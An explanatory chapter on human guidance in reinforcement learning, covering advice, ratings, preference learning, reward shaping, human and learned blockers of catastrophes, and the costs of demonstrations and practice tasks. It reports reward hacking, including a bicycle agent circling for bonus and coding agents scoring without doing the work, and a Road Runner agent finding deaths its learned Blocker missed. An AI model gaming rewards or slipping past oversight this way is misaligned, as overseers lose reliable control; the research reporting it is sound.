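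An algorithm can apply the same advice at different points. Suppose a person tells a robot to go down. The program can add reward for going down, raise the estimated value of that action, or raise its probability in the policy. It can also carry out the instruction once and let the robot learn from the result, so that bad advice doesn't directly change the robot's estimates.

A person can write a rule once and leave, because it applies in every state it describes. But they have to know the task and what the robot's sensors measure. A suggestion is easier to give, but the person has to keep watching the robot to give it at the right moment.

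### Rules and suggested actions

In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let an observer write if-then rules and loops for an agent that estimates action values with a neural network. Their program turned each rule into extra units and weights in that network. For the rule "if there is water on the right and the goal is below, go down", a new unit could receive 4 for each condition that holds, minus a fixed 6. Its total is +2 when both conditions hold and negative otherwise, and a positive total raises the value of going down. Later trial and error adjusted these weights like any others, so it could refine a good rule and gradually weaken a bad one.

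Good advice significantly raised the agent's reward at any stage of training. But the observer had to write the advice in a programming language, which excludes many people who know the task. Najar and Chetouani describe a later version in which the person states only which of two actions is preferable, without having to guess a value for either.

A person can spend less time watching an agent if it asks for a suggestion only when it is unsure. One measure of confidence is the gap between the probabilities of the agent's two most likely actions. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the gap is 0.05 and the agent should ask. If they are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the gap is 0.84 and it can act alone. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) mentions a robot system, HitL, that uses the uncertainty of its policy to decide when it needs human help. But a network can give a high probability to the wrong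 action in a situation it has never encountered, which is where a suggestion would be most useful.

### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built an agent that learns from ratings alone. A trainer watches it and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. TAMER, as they called the method, learns to predict these ratings and picks the action with the highest prediction. If $f(s,a)$ is a list of numbers describing the state and action, and $w$ a list of weights, the predicted rating is $\hat H(s,a)=w\cdot f(s,a)$. After a rating $h$, the update is

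$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,\bigl(h-w\cdot f(s,a)\bigr)\,f(s,a),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. With a single feature equal to 1, a prediction of 0.2, a rating of 1 and $\eta=0.1$, the prediction rises to 0.28. If the trainer presses nothing, TAMER makes no update, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

An ordinary agent adds up future rewards, but TAMER does not add up future ratings, because a trainer who disapproves of a step towards the cliff has already taken the cliff into account. TAMER also needs no random exploration in these tasks. When the trainer disapproves of an action, its predicted rating eventually falls below that of some alternative, which the agent then tries.

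In fast tasks, credit for feedback must also be divided among recent time steps. In Mountain Car, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to rate one action before the next begins. Knox and Stone assumed that a key press refers to something the trainer saw between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. If the press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The update uses the features of these steps, weighted by their credit.

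In an experiment by Knox and Stone, nine people trained agents to play Tetris by rating their play, after two practice runs. By the third game the agents cleared an average of 66 lines, while a conventional value-learning algorithm reached about 30 after hundreds of games. The best algorithms of the time eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they took thousands of games. Most of the trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further.

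### Inconsistent and mistaken advisers

Nineteen people trained agents in Mountain Car. The five best trainers' agents consistently beat a conventional algorithm, while the five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the better-tuned version of that algorithm. The four people without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

Knox and Stone suspect that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so a move that earned approval early may earn none later. Trainers also press "good" to encourage what they hope the agent will do next, so the algorithm credits the wrong action. Najar and Chetouani report that agents learned significantly better when trainers had a separate way to suggest actions.

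Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, treats ratings as uncertain evidence about which action is right. Suppose one of two actions is right, and each rating is correct with probability $C$. If the first action has received $\Delta$ more approvals than disapprovals, the probability that it is the right one is

$$\pi_F=\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}} .$$

With $C=0.8$, three approvals and one disapproval give $\Delta=2$ and a probability of 0.94. With $C=0.5$ the ratings are pure noise, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many arrive. The agent multiplies these probabilities by those of the policy it has learned from reward, $\pi_R$, and rescales:

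$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_R(a)\,\pi_F(a).$$

If the agent's own experience gives the first action a probability of 0.3, the combined probability is 0.87. If experience later lowers that 0.3 to 0.01, the combined probability falls to 0.14, so strong evidence from reward overrides the trainer's feedback. Griffith and colleagues found that combining the probabilities this way worked better than adding predicted ratings to the reward, and better than two other ways of using the predicted ratings when the agent chooses an action.

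The formula assumes errors are independent. Random errors tend to cancel, but a trainer who misunderstands the task repeats the same error. Ten mistaken approvals at $C=0.8$ produce odds of about a million to one in favour of the wrong action, and the agent would need a lot of experience to overturn them.

An agent can discover such a mistake only if it has another source of information. Torrey, Walker and colleagues turned what one agent had learned into advice for a related task, and their learner could refine or discard the advice after seeing the rewards. TAMER receives no reward from the task, so it has nothing to check its trainer's feedback against.

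### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two results is better than to put a number on either. The usual method fits a reward model to these choices, with the same formula as in DROPJ for the probability $p$ that a person will choose result $Y$ over $Y'$. If $\phi$ stands for the model's weights and $r_\phi$ for its predicted reward, a choice of $Y$ moves the weights in the direction that raises $\log p$:

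$$\phi\leftarrow\phi+\eta\,\nabla_\phi\log p=\phi+\eta\,(1-p)\,\nabla_\phi\bigl(r_\phi(Y)-r_\phi(Y')\bigr).$$

The factor is 0.05 for a choice the model gave a probability of 0.95 and 0.9 for one it gave 0.1, so choices the model rated less likely change it more. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the predicted rewards.

Developers of language models use this method on a large scale, and it has needed a great many comparisons. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) cut the number by more than a factor of ten when training a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open language model. The standard procedure collects all the comparisons of the original model's answers before training. Theirs updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, so the next comparisons are between answers from the improved model.

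The method also selects which answers to compare. For each prompt, the language model writes sixteen answers, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predict, for each pair, the probability that one answer will be chosen over the other. The method requests a choice between the two answers for which these predictions vary most. If all the networks predict 0.5, the answers are probably equally good and the choice would reveal little, but if half predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the choice will show which half is wrong. For example, when asked to label the sentiment of a sentence, the model produced "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which are useless to compare, as well as "positive" and "Neutral.", which make an informative comparison.

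Earlier methods that update continuously tended to collapse eventually. Asghari and colleagues avoided this by adding a small positive number $\epsilon$ to the signal that trains the language model. For an answer $Y$ compared with $Y'$, the signal is $p-\tfrac12+\epsilon$, which multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of $Y$. A KL penalty also keeps the model close to a running average of its own recent weights.

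With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched the standard procedure with 200,000. If each comparison took a person one minute, that would save about 3,000 hours. However, a reward model made all the choices and judged the results in place of people. It was based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Its choices were random draws from the same formula that the learner assumes, so they lacked the shifting standards and shared misunderstandings of real advisers. Part of the gain came from continuous updating, since a version that picked its pairs at random also did much better than the standard procedure. Asghari and colleagues predict a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, extrapolating well beyond their data.

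### Extra reward that preserves the best policy

Reward shaping also uses a person's knowledge, by adding reward for behaviour that looks like progress. An arbitrary bonus can change what the agent should do. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at the goal. A designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point. Without a time limit or discounting, the bicycle can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

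In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent loses the progress. Give each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, which is a guess at how promising the state is. The aim is a new reward that lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, and so leaves their ranking unchanged. The best possible values satisfy

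$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\bigr].$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides and write $Q'(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Since $Q^*(s',a')=Q'(s',a')+\Phi(s')$, this becomes

$$Q'(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q'(s',a')\bigr].$$

This is the same equation for a task with an extra reward of

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Adding up the reward over an episode of $N$ steps shows why no detour can exploit this bonus:

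$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\bigl(r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=G+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. The agent cannot influence $\Phi(s_0)$, because it is fixed before the agent acts. If the final state has a potential of zero, only the original return $G$ depends on what the agent does. For the bicycle, a potential that rises by 3 with each move towards the goal gives +3 for a move forward and −3 for a move back. These cancel, so going back and forth still loses 2 points per pair of moves.

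*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that shaping can make an agent prefer a worse ending if the final potential is not zero. For example, an agent can end the episode in a state worth 0 or in one worth 100. If a designer gives the first a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, the shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100+10\gamma$, and the agent prefers the first whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

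Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced potential-based reward shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. The agent is still trying to learn that value, so the designer has to use a rough estimate, such as one based on the distance to the goal. The benefit can be small. In tests on a simulated running humanoid, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only slightly faster learning than with ordinary bonuses, although the results depended less on how the designer scaled the reward. Because of the guarantee, a potential also cannot make the agent avoid a harm that the original reward doesn't penalize. On the island, for example, if the potential is minus the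 distance to the goal and there is no discounting, it adds 4 points to every finished episode, whether the robot reaches the goal or drowns.

### Blocking an agent's mistakes

An intervention can stop a harmful action before it happens, rather than rating it afterwards. The person intervening does not need exact knowledge of the task. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, consider an adviser whose estimate of each action's value is off by at most $\beta$. If the adviser blocks every action whose estimated value is more than $2\beta$ below the highest estimate, the best action is never blocked, and every remaining action is within $4\beta$ of it in true value. An adviser on the island could be off by 5 points and still always block the step into the water.

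*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested how long a person would have to keep overseeing the agent. It defined a catastrophe in each of three Atari games. In Pong, the agent must keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own barriers. In Road Runner, it must not die on the first level, which mostly means staying away from a pursuing coyote. The overseer could prevent all of these catastrophes at the last moment, without any skill at the game.

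For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The program recorded each state, the proposed action and whether the researcher blocked it. The team then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They first set it to block anything even slightly suspicious, then relaxed it until the agent could learn the game. The Blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training and stayed in place permanently, like a shield learned from examples.

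Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker overseeing them, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also prevented every catastrophe when used with other agents, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that had the same human protection at first and afterwards received only penalties. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but they never stopped causing them. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience contains no examples of the penalty, and updates that improve the rest of its play gradually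 overwrite what it learned. It then enters the zone again and has to relearn to avoid it. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

A further test supports this explanation. A protected agent that kept learning attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. Removing the randomness from its choices did not lower this rate, but switching off learning cut it to about one in 300, and doing both brought it to zero. The Blocker doesn't forget, because its training ends before it takes over.

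Road Runner was harder because the agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by playing the second. This rewards it for finding deaths that the Blocker does not recognise. With an early Blocker, deaths were rare until the agent had played 16 million frames. It then learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker had apparently not learned to recognise danger in that position.

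The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting their own labelling mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had used for training. The retrained Blocker reduced deaths from 2,000 to 100 per million frames, compared with 5,000 for an agent without oversight.

### The price of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time, $C$, as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}} .$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of example catastrophes the classifier needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the person sees for each catastrophe. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours.

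The total was this low because an untrained agent constantly heads for the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If training had started with such an agent, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. A better agent can therefore take more time to oversee, because the overseer waits longer for each mistake.

Other dangers appear only late in a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player can fall to its death from ledges in many rooms, and algorithms of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach them all. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a human would have to watch for at least a year. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years.

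"Trial without Error" suggests using an agent that seeks out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them, or letting the person rest when the agent is far from danger. The second idea needs a program that never misses a new danger, which is nearly as hard to build as a perfect Blocker, the program trained to take over the blocking from the person.

### Corrections on real robots

Robot researchers have since made human intervention practical for a different purpose, teaching a robot to complete its task. The person takes the controls when the robot is about to fail and shows it what to do. HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), stores demonstrations and corrections in replay buffers and keeps learning from them along with the robot's own attempts. The robot also learns from reward, so it can improve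 on the person's corrections.

Later systems use corrections in other ways. *Semantics-to-Contact* describes two such systems, Rac, which learns from corrections how to recover from errors in long tasks, and HAPO, which uses them to steer large pretrained robot models away from unsatisfactory movements. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), a robot arm started each of five tasks with 20 successful demonstrations, then practised while a person corrected it with a hand controller. The tasks included precise assembly and handling soft objects. The researchers tested the final policies without human help because frequent corrections can hide how little the robot has learned.

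These robots need a manageable amount of human time because they start with a partly competent policy and practise briefly. At ten actions a second, the 19 minutes of practice in *EXPO-FT* come to about 11,000 actions, compared with the 100 million frames used for Montezuma's Revenge. The espresso-making robot could also do part of its job before people began correcting it.

This does not remove the need for the human labor that Saunders and colleagues calculated. A robot that drops parts fails often enough for a person to correct it many times an hour, but one that might injure someone once in 100,000 actions would give that person almost nothing to correct and an automatic Blocker almost nothing to learn from.

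## What these methods cost outside robotics

Most of the experiments so far used robots or games, so it is unclear what constraints, world models and human guidance would require in an office, a hospital or a school. Some tasks are easier outside robotics. Recording a person at a computer takes less equipment and preparation than recording a robot, and in programming and mathematics a machine can often check an answer for almost nothing. The methods become much harder to use where nobody can measure the harm, simulate the people involved or undo a mistake.

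### What robotics supplies

A roboticist starts with equations of motion that apply to every robot and can use them in a simulator or a learned model. Sensors also directly measure the quantities behind many hazards, such as the distance to a wall or the force on a gripper.

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call a step-by-step constraint explicit if a formula can check it. If the system is too complicated for a formula, the constraint is implicit, and a function that recognises violations has to be learned. A speed limit is explicit, but a rule against upsetting customers is implicit, and learning to recognise violations would take many examples of upset customers.

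Robots can also learn skills from other robots' recordings. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with over a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot. They trained a large model on data from nine robot arms and tested it on a Google robot, using skills that appeared in another arm's recordings but not in the Google robot's own. The model succeeded in 76% of trials, compared with 27% for a similar model trained without the other robots' data. When the researchers left out only the recordings from the arm that had the skills, success fell to 43%. But the benefit depended on the model's size. Where a robot already had plenty of data, a small model trained on the pooled recordings did worse than one trained only on that robot's recordings.

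### What other fields lack

In software, the effect of a click depends on the program rather than on physical laws, and the program's owner can change it overnight. The human body does obey physical laws, but doctors measure only a small part of its state and may wait weeks for the outcome. A tutoring or recommendation system has to infer what people know or want from their answers and choices.

Rules also depend more on context. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, argue that writing cost functions by hand becomes laborious and error-prone when rules vary with the situation and change often. One of their examples, "keep left unless overtaking", comes from driving, so robots face the same problem once they leave the laboratory. Some researchers want designers to state such rules in ordinary language, partly because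 writing them as mathematics takes expertise, as Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*.

### A robot arm and a shopping agent

Consider a robot arm that must not hit a person, and a software agent that must not make an unauthorised purchase.

| | Robot arm | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the violation? | A safety engineer, as a minimum distance or a maximum force | The account holder and the employer, whose rules may conflict |
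| What sensor detects it? | Cameras, laser scanners and force sensors | The payment record shows the purchase, but not always whether anyone authorised it |
| What simulator reproduces it? | A physics simulator with a moving human figure | A copy of each shop, plus a model of what the user would approve |
| Who can demonstrate the task? | An operator with a robot and a hand controller | Almost any computer user can show how to buy, but only someone who knows the rules can show when not to |
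| How long does the knowledge stay valid? | Until the arm, its tools or the workspace changes | Until the website, the budget or the user's wishes change, perhaps the same day |

The arm's rule fits on one line. If a person approaches at a speed of at most $v_p$, the arm moves at up to $v_a$, and the system needs $t$ seconds to detect the person and stop, it should begin stopping when the distance between them falls to

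$$d=(v_p+v_a)\,t .$$

With speeds of 1.6 and 1 metres per second and a delay of half a second, $d$ is 1.3 metres. If a new arm moves at 2 metres per second, the engineer recalculates and gets 1.8 metres. Predicting where a person will step is difficult, so the formula uses the worst case instead, as the shield for the water tank did.

Suppose a user asks the shopping agent for a printer cartridge under $50. A price limit rules out a cartridge at $60, but allows one at $45 that fits a different printer or comes with a monthly subscription. To recognise those mistakes, the agent needs information about which printer the user has and whether the user would have agreed to a subscription.

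A simple safeguard is to block every payment until the user confirms it. This works from the first day and needs no model of the shops. But at 20 seconds per confirmation, 200 purchases a day take over an hour of the user's attention, and a person who approves that many may stop reading the requests. Asking only about purchases above $100 saves time but lets through any number of smaller ones.

Violations are therefore easier to define and detect for the arm, and the knowledge lasts longer. Demonstrations are easier to get for the shopping agent, and its mistakes are often less serious than an injury from the arm, because buyers can return many purchases.

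### What demonstrations cost

Robot recordings are scarce because, unlike text and pictures, they can't simply be taken from the internet. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes what it took to collect a varied set in homes, offices and laboratories. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the closest counterpart for computer use, a dataset collected by recording people at their own computers.

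| | DROID | OpenCUA |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 76,000 successful, plus about 16,000 failures | 22,625 |
| Average length | About 17 seconds | About 19 actions |
| People | 50 | 634, all part-time |
| Duration of the project | 12 months | 6 months |
| Equipment | 18 identical robot set-ups at 13 institutions | The participants' own computers |

DROID's 50 collectors recorded 350 hours of successful demonstrations in a year, an average of only seven hours each. That total leaves out much of their work, because at every new location a collector had to move the robot, position and calibrate the cameras, and list the possible tasks, usually for about 20 minutes of recording. Adding DROID to the training data improved robots' performance by an average of 20% over methods that used earlier large datasets.

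The computer-use demonstrations cost about $20,000, or less than $1 each. At the reported speed of ten tasks an hour, they took about 2,300 hours of work. The expected ranking is reversed on this measure because office demonstrations need no robots or travel.

However, only 13% of these tasks involved professional knowledge, and the agent learned little from demonstrations alone. A model trained directly on about 27,000 recordings succeeded in 4.4% of tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark that uses real desktop software. The team then had a language model write out reasoning for each recorded step, at about $0.60 per task, which brought the total cost of the dataset to about $32,000. Adding this reasoning, more data and a larger model raised the success rate to 45%. Some of the remaining failures came from missing knowledge of particular programs, such as the spreadsheet function for looking up values,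 which one agent needed to fill in a table.

Detailed recordings of experts are still rare. *CUA-Suite* (2026) adds 55 hours of continuous video of people using computer programs. The largest earlier open dataset had 2 million screenshots, equivalent to less than 20 hours of video.

### What practice costs

An agent that learns by practising needs a task, somewhere to attempt it, and a grader, usually a program, that decides whether the agent succeeded. Together these cost far more than a demonstration. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use such tasks for language models. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A complex software-engineering task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Buyers who wanted exclusive use paid four to five times as much.

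The copies of websites and programs that agents practise on cost extra. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put the price of a website copy at about $20,000. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. Over 200 tasks, the cheaper copy adds $100 per task and the more expensive one adds $1,500.

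Even the cheapest of these tasks costs over 200 times as much as an OpenCUA demonstration. The difference comes partly from professional expertise and partly from the grader. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about agents that earn a high score without doing the work. For example, an agent asked to fix an old bug may look up a later version of the program that already contains the fix. Builders need many rounds of testing to remove such loopholes. They also have to set the right difficulty, because an agent learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3% before training.

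Expert time can be expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters are advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, twenty times what OpenAI paid its Minecraft players for Video PreTraining. At that rate, the 4.4 hours of human oversight that Saunders and colleagues needed for Pong would cost $1,760, and the 110 days they estimated for an agent that rarely errs would cost more than $1 million.

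Computing adds to the cost. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model attempts each task 64 times, writing 500,000 tokens (pieces of words) per attempt at $15 per million tokens. That costs $480, or $2,400 if developers reuse the task in five training runs, so saving a few hundred dollars on a poor task would waste more money on computing than it saved. Mechanize sells reinforcement learning tasks, and its total depends directly on these assumptions. At 50,000 tokens per attempt, the total would be $240.

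Large AI companies can afford these prices. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year. A hospital that wanted 1,000 tasks for its own procedures would pay up to $2 million at the usual rates and spread the cost over far fewer users.

### Sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about the best doses. An agent cannot try random doses on patients, so it has to learn from records of how doctors treated past patients.

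In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues trained such an agent, the AI Clinician, on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions. They divided each record into four-hour steps and grouped doses of fluids and vasopressors into 25 combinations. The agent received a positive reward if the patient survived and a negative reward if the patient died. They estimated from other hospitals' records that its policy would do better than the doctors had, but no patient had received treatment based on it.

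Such an estimate has to come from patients whose doctors happened to do what the agent recommends. The usual method is importance sampling. In its simplest form, it estimates the return of a new policy $\pi$ from $n$ patients as

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})},$$

where $G_i$ is patient $i$'s return and $\pi_b$ is the doctors' policy, which also has to be estimated. The product gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles the new policy.

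Suppose the new policy always recommends one dose, and doctors choose that dose 60% of the time. Treatment over 72 hours involves 18 decisions, so the chance that a patient's whole treatment matches the policy is $0.6^{18}$, or about one in 10,000. In a database of 10,000 patients, the estimate would depend on about one person, with a weight of nearly 10,000, and the policy would look excellent or terrible depending on whether that person survived. With 90% agreement at each step, about 1,500 patients would match. The records can therefore be used to evaluate a policy close to current practice fairly well, but they provide little evidence about a policy that differs enough to be a major improvement.

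Another problem, which more records would not solve, is that doctors give the most treatment to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die. If the recorded state leaves out something the doctors saw at the bedside, intensive treatment will look harmful. Gottesman and colleagues described in 2019 how agents trained on sepsis records had recommended very little treatment for the most severely ill. Nearly all such patients in the data had received intensive treatment, and many had died, so the untried alternative looked better. A KL penalty for departing from the doctors' policy would discourage such advice, but also real improvements.

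### Simulated students and uncertain rules

Experts often know roughly what works but can't state it exactly. Research on film recommendations suggests that viewers like variety, but that could mean three genres in the last five films or four in the last ten. *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Theocharous and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that lets the designer supply several versions of a constraint and finds out by trial which one helps. These constraints are meant to speed up learning and need not prevent harm.

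Each constraint is an action mask. The method, CSRL, trains a separate learner under each constraint, and the designer can include one learner with no constraint at all. Before every episode, it picks the learner $k$ with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_k+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln h}{n_k}},$$

where $\hat\mu_k$ is the learner's average return so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $h$ is the number of episodes so far, and $n_k$ is how many of them this learner has controlled. The second term favours learners with few trials. Suppose that after 100 episodes one learner has averaged 0.6 over 90 of them and another 0.4 over 10. With $c=1$ they score 0.83 and 1.08, so the second gets the next episode despite its lower average. The other learners can also use the data from that episode, as far as their own constraints allow.

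With this rule, CSRL can take a long time to abandon a bad constraint, so it also eliminates learners. It drops a learner if that learner's value estimates have stopped changing, another learner has a higher average return, and a less restrictive remaining learner allows everything the dropped one did. Because of the last condition, a mistaken elimination never rules out a good policy.

Mu and colleagues tested CSRL on simulated algebra students, film viewers and HIV patients, and on Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft game. For the students, they generated 13 charts showing which problems should come before others. For the patients, they used the best treatment policies for other groups of patients. The table gives the number of episodes before the average return reached 90% of the highest observed. SSBAS is an earlier method that chooses among learners but never eliminates any.

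| Task | CSRL | SSBAS | No constraint | Best constraint, known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 790 | 2,410 | about 16,000 | 360 |
| Film viewers | 1,408 | 1,402 | 2,160 | 0 |
| HIV patients | 288 | 7,875 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Lunar Lander | 580 | 3,011 | 1,600 | 201 |

CSRL helped most in the student task, where the agent had 51 problems to choose from and random exploration wasted the most time. On the last two tasks, SSBAS took longer than an agent with no constraints, so a set of doubtful rules can be worse than none if the method is slow to discard the bad ones. Committing to a single rule is also risky. In the student task, the agent with the strictest chart of problems learned quickly but settled at a much lower return.

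Needing fewer episodes would matter even more with real people, but 790 episodes would still mean 790 courses of study under an agent that was still learning. The researchers therefore used simulators, which show how hard it is to model people. The student simulator is a neural network trained on about 407,000 answers from 3,274 students. During a simulated course, it treats every answer as correct, on the assumption that students use textbooks and other help until they solve the problem, so it doesn't represent students who give up or guess.

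The film simulator has a different weakness. Mu and colleagues fitted it to 100,000 real ratings and adapted it so that the variety of recent films affects both a viewer's ratings and the chance of leaving. They then tested constraints that require variety, so part of the benefit depends on an effect they had built in. They drew the effect on leaving from data, but the evidence was weak. The estimated chance of leaving after each film fell from 1.4% with two recent genres to about 1.0% with five, which would lengthen an average session from about 71 films to 98. The difference was barely statistically significant ($p=0.047$).

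Old ratings also can't show how viewers would react to a new recommender, since people may change their habits in response to it. Apart from wear, a robot's joints don't change when a new policy controls them.

### Where checking is cheap

Programming is one of the easiest fields in which to create practice tasks because many projects already include tests that show whether a program works. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automatic pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 public projects. It kept a change only if it made at least one failing test pass and didn't break any passing tests. This produced 21,336 tasks, each with tests that can grade a solution. A related method, SWE-smith, inserts bugs into working programs and keeps those that make a test fail.

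Barber and Denain's interviewees also found mathematics problems easy to produce, because many have an answer that a program can check. For formal proofs, a proof checker verifies every step, so an agent can try any number of wrong arguments without harm. Software tests are less complete, because one program can be much better designed than another that passes the same tests, and a grader that runs only the tests will score them the same.

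| Field | Can a program check the result? | Is there a good simulator? | Can mistakes be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go and video games | Yes | The game itself | Yes |
| Formal mathematics | Yes | None needed | Yes |
| Programming | Partly, with tests | A copy of the project | Yes, in the copy |
| Robot arm near people | Mostly | Good for the arm, poor for people | Not injuries |
| Online shopping | The price, but not the user's intention | Copies of websites | Often |
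| Sepsis treatment | Survival, but only later | No reliable one | No |
| Teaching | Partly, with exams | Poor | Lost time cannot be recovered |

These three properties predict cost better than whether a task involves robotics. They also explain why some robot tasks are expensive. For example, when a household robot must fold a shirt neatly without annoying its owner, the result is hard to measure and the owner is hard to simulate.

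These properties partly substitute for one another. With a good simulator, the permanence of real mistakes matters less, because the agent makes most of its mistakes in simulation. If mistakes are easy to undo, the agent can practise in the real environment without a simulator. Measurement is harder to replace, since an agent cannot learn from practice if nobody can tell whether an attempt went well. But a measurable outcome is not enough on its own. Survival from sepsis is one of the clearest outcomes in medicine, and researchers still could not establish from old records whether the AI Clinician's advice would save lives.

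## Written rules and descriptions as prior knowledge

People who can't write a cost function for a shopping agent can usually still describe in a sentence what it must not buy. But a learning algorithm works with numbers, so the sentence has to be converted into a form it can compute with. For example, "the robot is not waterproof" can become a constraint against entering water, a penalty for entering it, or a prediction of what happens if the robot does. All three uses depend on grounding, which means linking words to the states, objects and actions that the agent encounters.

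### From a sentence to a map of forbidden cells

Even a short rule can be awkward to write formally. Yang and colleagues give the example "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water". As a constraint on the states $s_0,s_1,\dots$ it becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbf 1[s_t\in\text{lava}]\;\mathbf 1[s_{t'}\notin\text{water for all }t'<t]=0,$$

where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

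The HazardWorld benchmark tests whether an agent can learn from a rule written as a sentence, using a grid world and a simulated robot. Crowd workers saw a picture and a rule and restated the rule in their own words, producing 984 sentences for the grid world and 2,381 for the robot. Some rules limit how often the agent may enter a hazard, some set a minimum distance from it, and some forbid it only after another event, such as entering water after stepping on grass.

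| | Grid | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | Ball 1, box 2, key 3 | 4 for reaching a goal |
| Hazards | Lava, water, grass | Puddles, vases, pillars, buttons, moving cubes |
| What the agent observes | 7 by 7 cells of a 13 by 13 grid | 109 numbers, such as speed and distances |
| Sentences for training and testing | 787 and 197 | 1,905 and 476 |
| Maps for training and testing | 10,000 and 5,000 | 10,000 and 1,000 |
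| New in the test | The key loses 3 points | Four more goals on each map |

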